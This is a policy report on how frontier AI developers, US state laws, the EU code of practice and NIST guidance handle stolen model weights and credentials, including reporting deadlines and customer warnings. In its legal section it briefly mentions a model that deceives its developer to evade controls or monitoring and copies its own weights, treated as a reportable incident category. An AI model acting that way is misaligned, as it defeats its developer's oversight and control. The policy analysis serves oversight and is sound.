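Google DeepMind had published the least about handling serious incidents when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the companies in late 2025. Its *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists formal response plans at OpenAI, with response leads and staff on call, but "no information found" on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does discuss telling governments about a model, but this depends on how dangerous the model has become, not on whether someone has stolen it.

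Neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's framework commits the company to replacing credentials, filters or models across every deployment, and neither sets a deadline for warning customers. The companies may well have detailed private plans, but customers can't rely on plans they have never seen, or prepare their own part in them.

### When a theft becomes reportable

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost the same words. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

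- access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights without permission "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

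Under these laws, a theft of weights is therefore not reportable by itself. If a thief copied a model in January and nobody was hurt until November, the developer would have nothing to report until then, and even then only if it connected the injury with the theft. The Navy's rule was to assume compromise rather than wait for harm.

All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't become one until it has injured someone. Oddly, the fourth category might require immediate reporting if a model deceived its developer and copied its own weights, but would not if a human thief copied the same files.

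New York nearly had a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act its legislature passed in 2025 covered a theft of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with California's definition.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California, which gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same deadline. In both states, the 72 hours can start before the developer is certain, which is closer to the Navy's approach, but not before the injury.

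The laws also leave out many companies that hold weights. They apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that smaller firms above this threshold must still report incidents, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to the more extensive duties. But these laws don't require a company that only hosts someone else's model to report a theft from its machines.

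The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 would have fallen far below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. The model had 70 billion weights, so each token would have taken about 4.2 × 10¹¹ calculations. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 240 trillion tokens, many times what developers used then.

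The European Union's code of practice is stricter about theft. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or damage to property. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the copying of model weights. A developer must send its first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model is involved, or within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The developer must also explain what it has done or intends to do about the incident, so it needs some response within days, but the code lets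 the developer decide what that response is.

| Rule | Is theft of weights reportable without an injury? | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Must the developer warn other customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No |
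| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | AI Office | No |

### Reports that customers never see

None of these rules requires a developer to tell the other customers who run the stolen model. Those customers are also unlikely to hear about the theft from the government, because the three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

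Stolen credentials don't appear in the states' definitions. Other laws may require a warning if the thief also took personal information, as with Uber's drivers, but an API key is not usually personal information. A contract may also require a warning.

The Fireworks breach shows how little a report to the government would help by itself. Fireworks mainly runs models that others have trained, so the state laws probably don't cover it. If they had covered it and the breach had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline starting on 6 October would have expired on 9 October and a 15-day deadline on 21 October, both before the attack on Cursor's extension marketplace on 29 October. But the report would have gone to a state office with no duty to pass it on to Cursor, the company that could have disabled the key.

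The states require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A theft that injures no one is not a critical safety incident, so a developer can meet this requirement without mentioning such a theft.

A large developer must also comply with whatever it publishes in its framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote that it would replace every customer's credentials within two days of a theft, a state could penalise it for taking three. The risk of a penalty would make the promise more reliable for customers, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

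### NIST's advice on lost keys

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for much more specific preparation when the stolen secret is a cryptographic key. Its guidance on key management, SP 800-57, calls for a written compromise-recovery plan that staff can easily find. The plan should name who to notify and who will do the recovery work, explain how to issue new keys, and include an inventory of all the keys. It should also provide for someone to monitor the replacement and make sure it covers every affected key.

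The last two items would have helped in several of the earlier cases. With an accurate inventory, officials in 1968 would have known that the Pueblo still had its November keys. At Cloudflare, someone checking the rotation against a complete list might have asked why four credentials were still active.

NIST's incident response guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), covers any kind of cyberattack. It treats incident response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management, not as something that begins when an attack is detected. It advises organisations to keep their plans up to date, practise them, include suppliers in the planning, and notify affected outsiders after an incident. Private companies can ignore the guidance, since NIST does not regulate them.

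A developer could apply SP 800-57 to credentials almost unchanged, since replacing a stolen key shuts the thief out. The plan for weights couldn't end with replacement, because the thief could keep using the stolen copy after the developer deployed a new model. The inventory would list every machine that holds the weights, including those of customers and hosts, and the other secrets stored with them. The plan would also say who can order a deployment to shut down, how to reach each customer through a channel the intruder doesn't control, and which of an agent's permissions customers should withdraw while the developer looks for weaknesses in the stolen model.

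### Proposals for stronger rules

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known study of the problem, concentrates on keeping thieves out. Legislators have paid some attention to what happens after a theft. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut their models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A developer that had built and tested a shutdown switch could have stopped all the copies under its own control while it investigated, though not the copy on a thief's computer. The later bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement.

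The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments from June 2026, would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would close the largest gap in the state laws. The proposal is narrower than those laws in one way, because it covers copying and malicious modification but not access alone. A developer that found an intruder on a server holding its weights, but could not tell whether the intruder had copied them, might decide it had nothing to report. Cloudflare faced the same uncertainty about its source code in 2023 and assumed the intruder had copied it.

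Anthropic also wants channels for developers to report distillation campaigns to the government and to one another. But the proposal does not require developers to warn customers or prepare a plan for replacing anything.

### Should plans be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory plans is that much of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the company that has to respond. The Fireworks breach, for example, harmed Uber's drivers and Cursor's users. A company that bears only part of the harm will tend to prepare too little, and may delay a warning that would embarrass it. Planning early is also much easier than improvising, because a developer can spend months building an inventory before a theft but needs it within hours afterward.

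The record of thefts of valuable weights is too short to support much confidence that the risk is low, although critics can reasonably object that known thefts are rare and a plan costs money every year. Suppose ten developers each guarded a valuable model for three years and none of them lost it. If each had a chance p of a theft every year, the probability of no thefts would be (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. That record is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly one in ten per developer per year. A plan that cost $2 million a year and would prevent $100 million of damage in a theft would be worth having at any risk above 2%.

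There may also have been more thefts than are known. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for declining to share security incidents in the past. Victims probably miss some thefts themselves. This possible undercount weakens the critics' argument, but it also means nobody can show how much a compulsory plan would achieve.

A more serious concern is that a published plan could help attackers. They could use an inventory of every deployment as a list of targets, much as a foreign service could have used the Pueblo's manuals to learn which keys to steal. A thief who knew the order in which a company replaces its credentials could save the ones replaced last for later use. But a law can require a plan without requiring the company to publish all of it. California lets developers remove details that would endanger their security,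 provided they keep the full version for five years. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to examine large developers' unredacted documents every year.

A law could also require a developer to replace a stolen model everywhere, which would be expensive and nearly useless. Thousands of customers might lose a working service, and the thief would still have the copy. If a rule required the developer to warn every customer immediately, the warning could alert an intruder, who might then hurry or hide before staff had shut off access.

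These objections are much stronger against a rule that dictates the response than against one that requires preparation. It would be reasonable to require every developer and host to keep an inventory, practise rotating the credentials on it, and warn customers within a few days of a suspected theft, with a short delay if investigators need one. The developer would still decide whether to withdraw the model. Unlike the state laws, such a rule would have to cover hosts like Fireworks.
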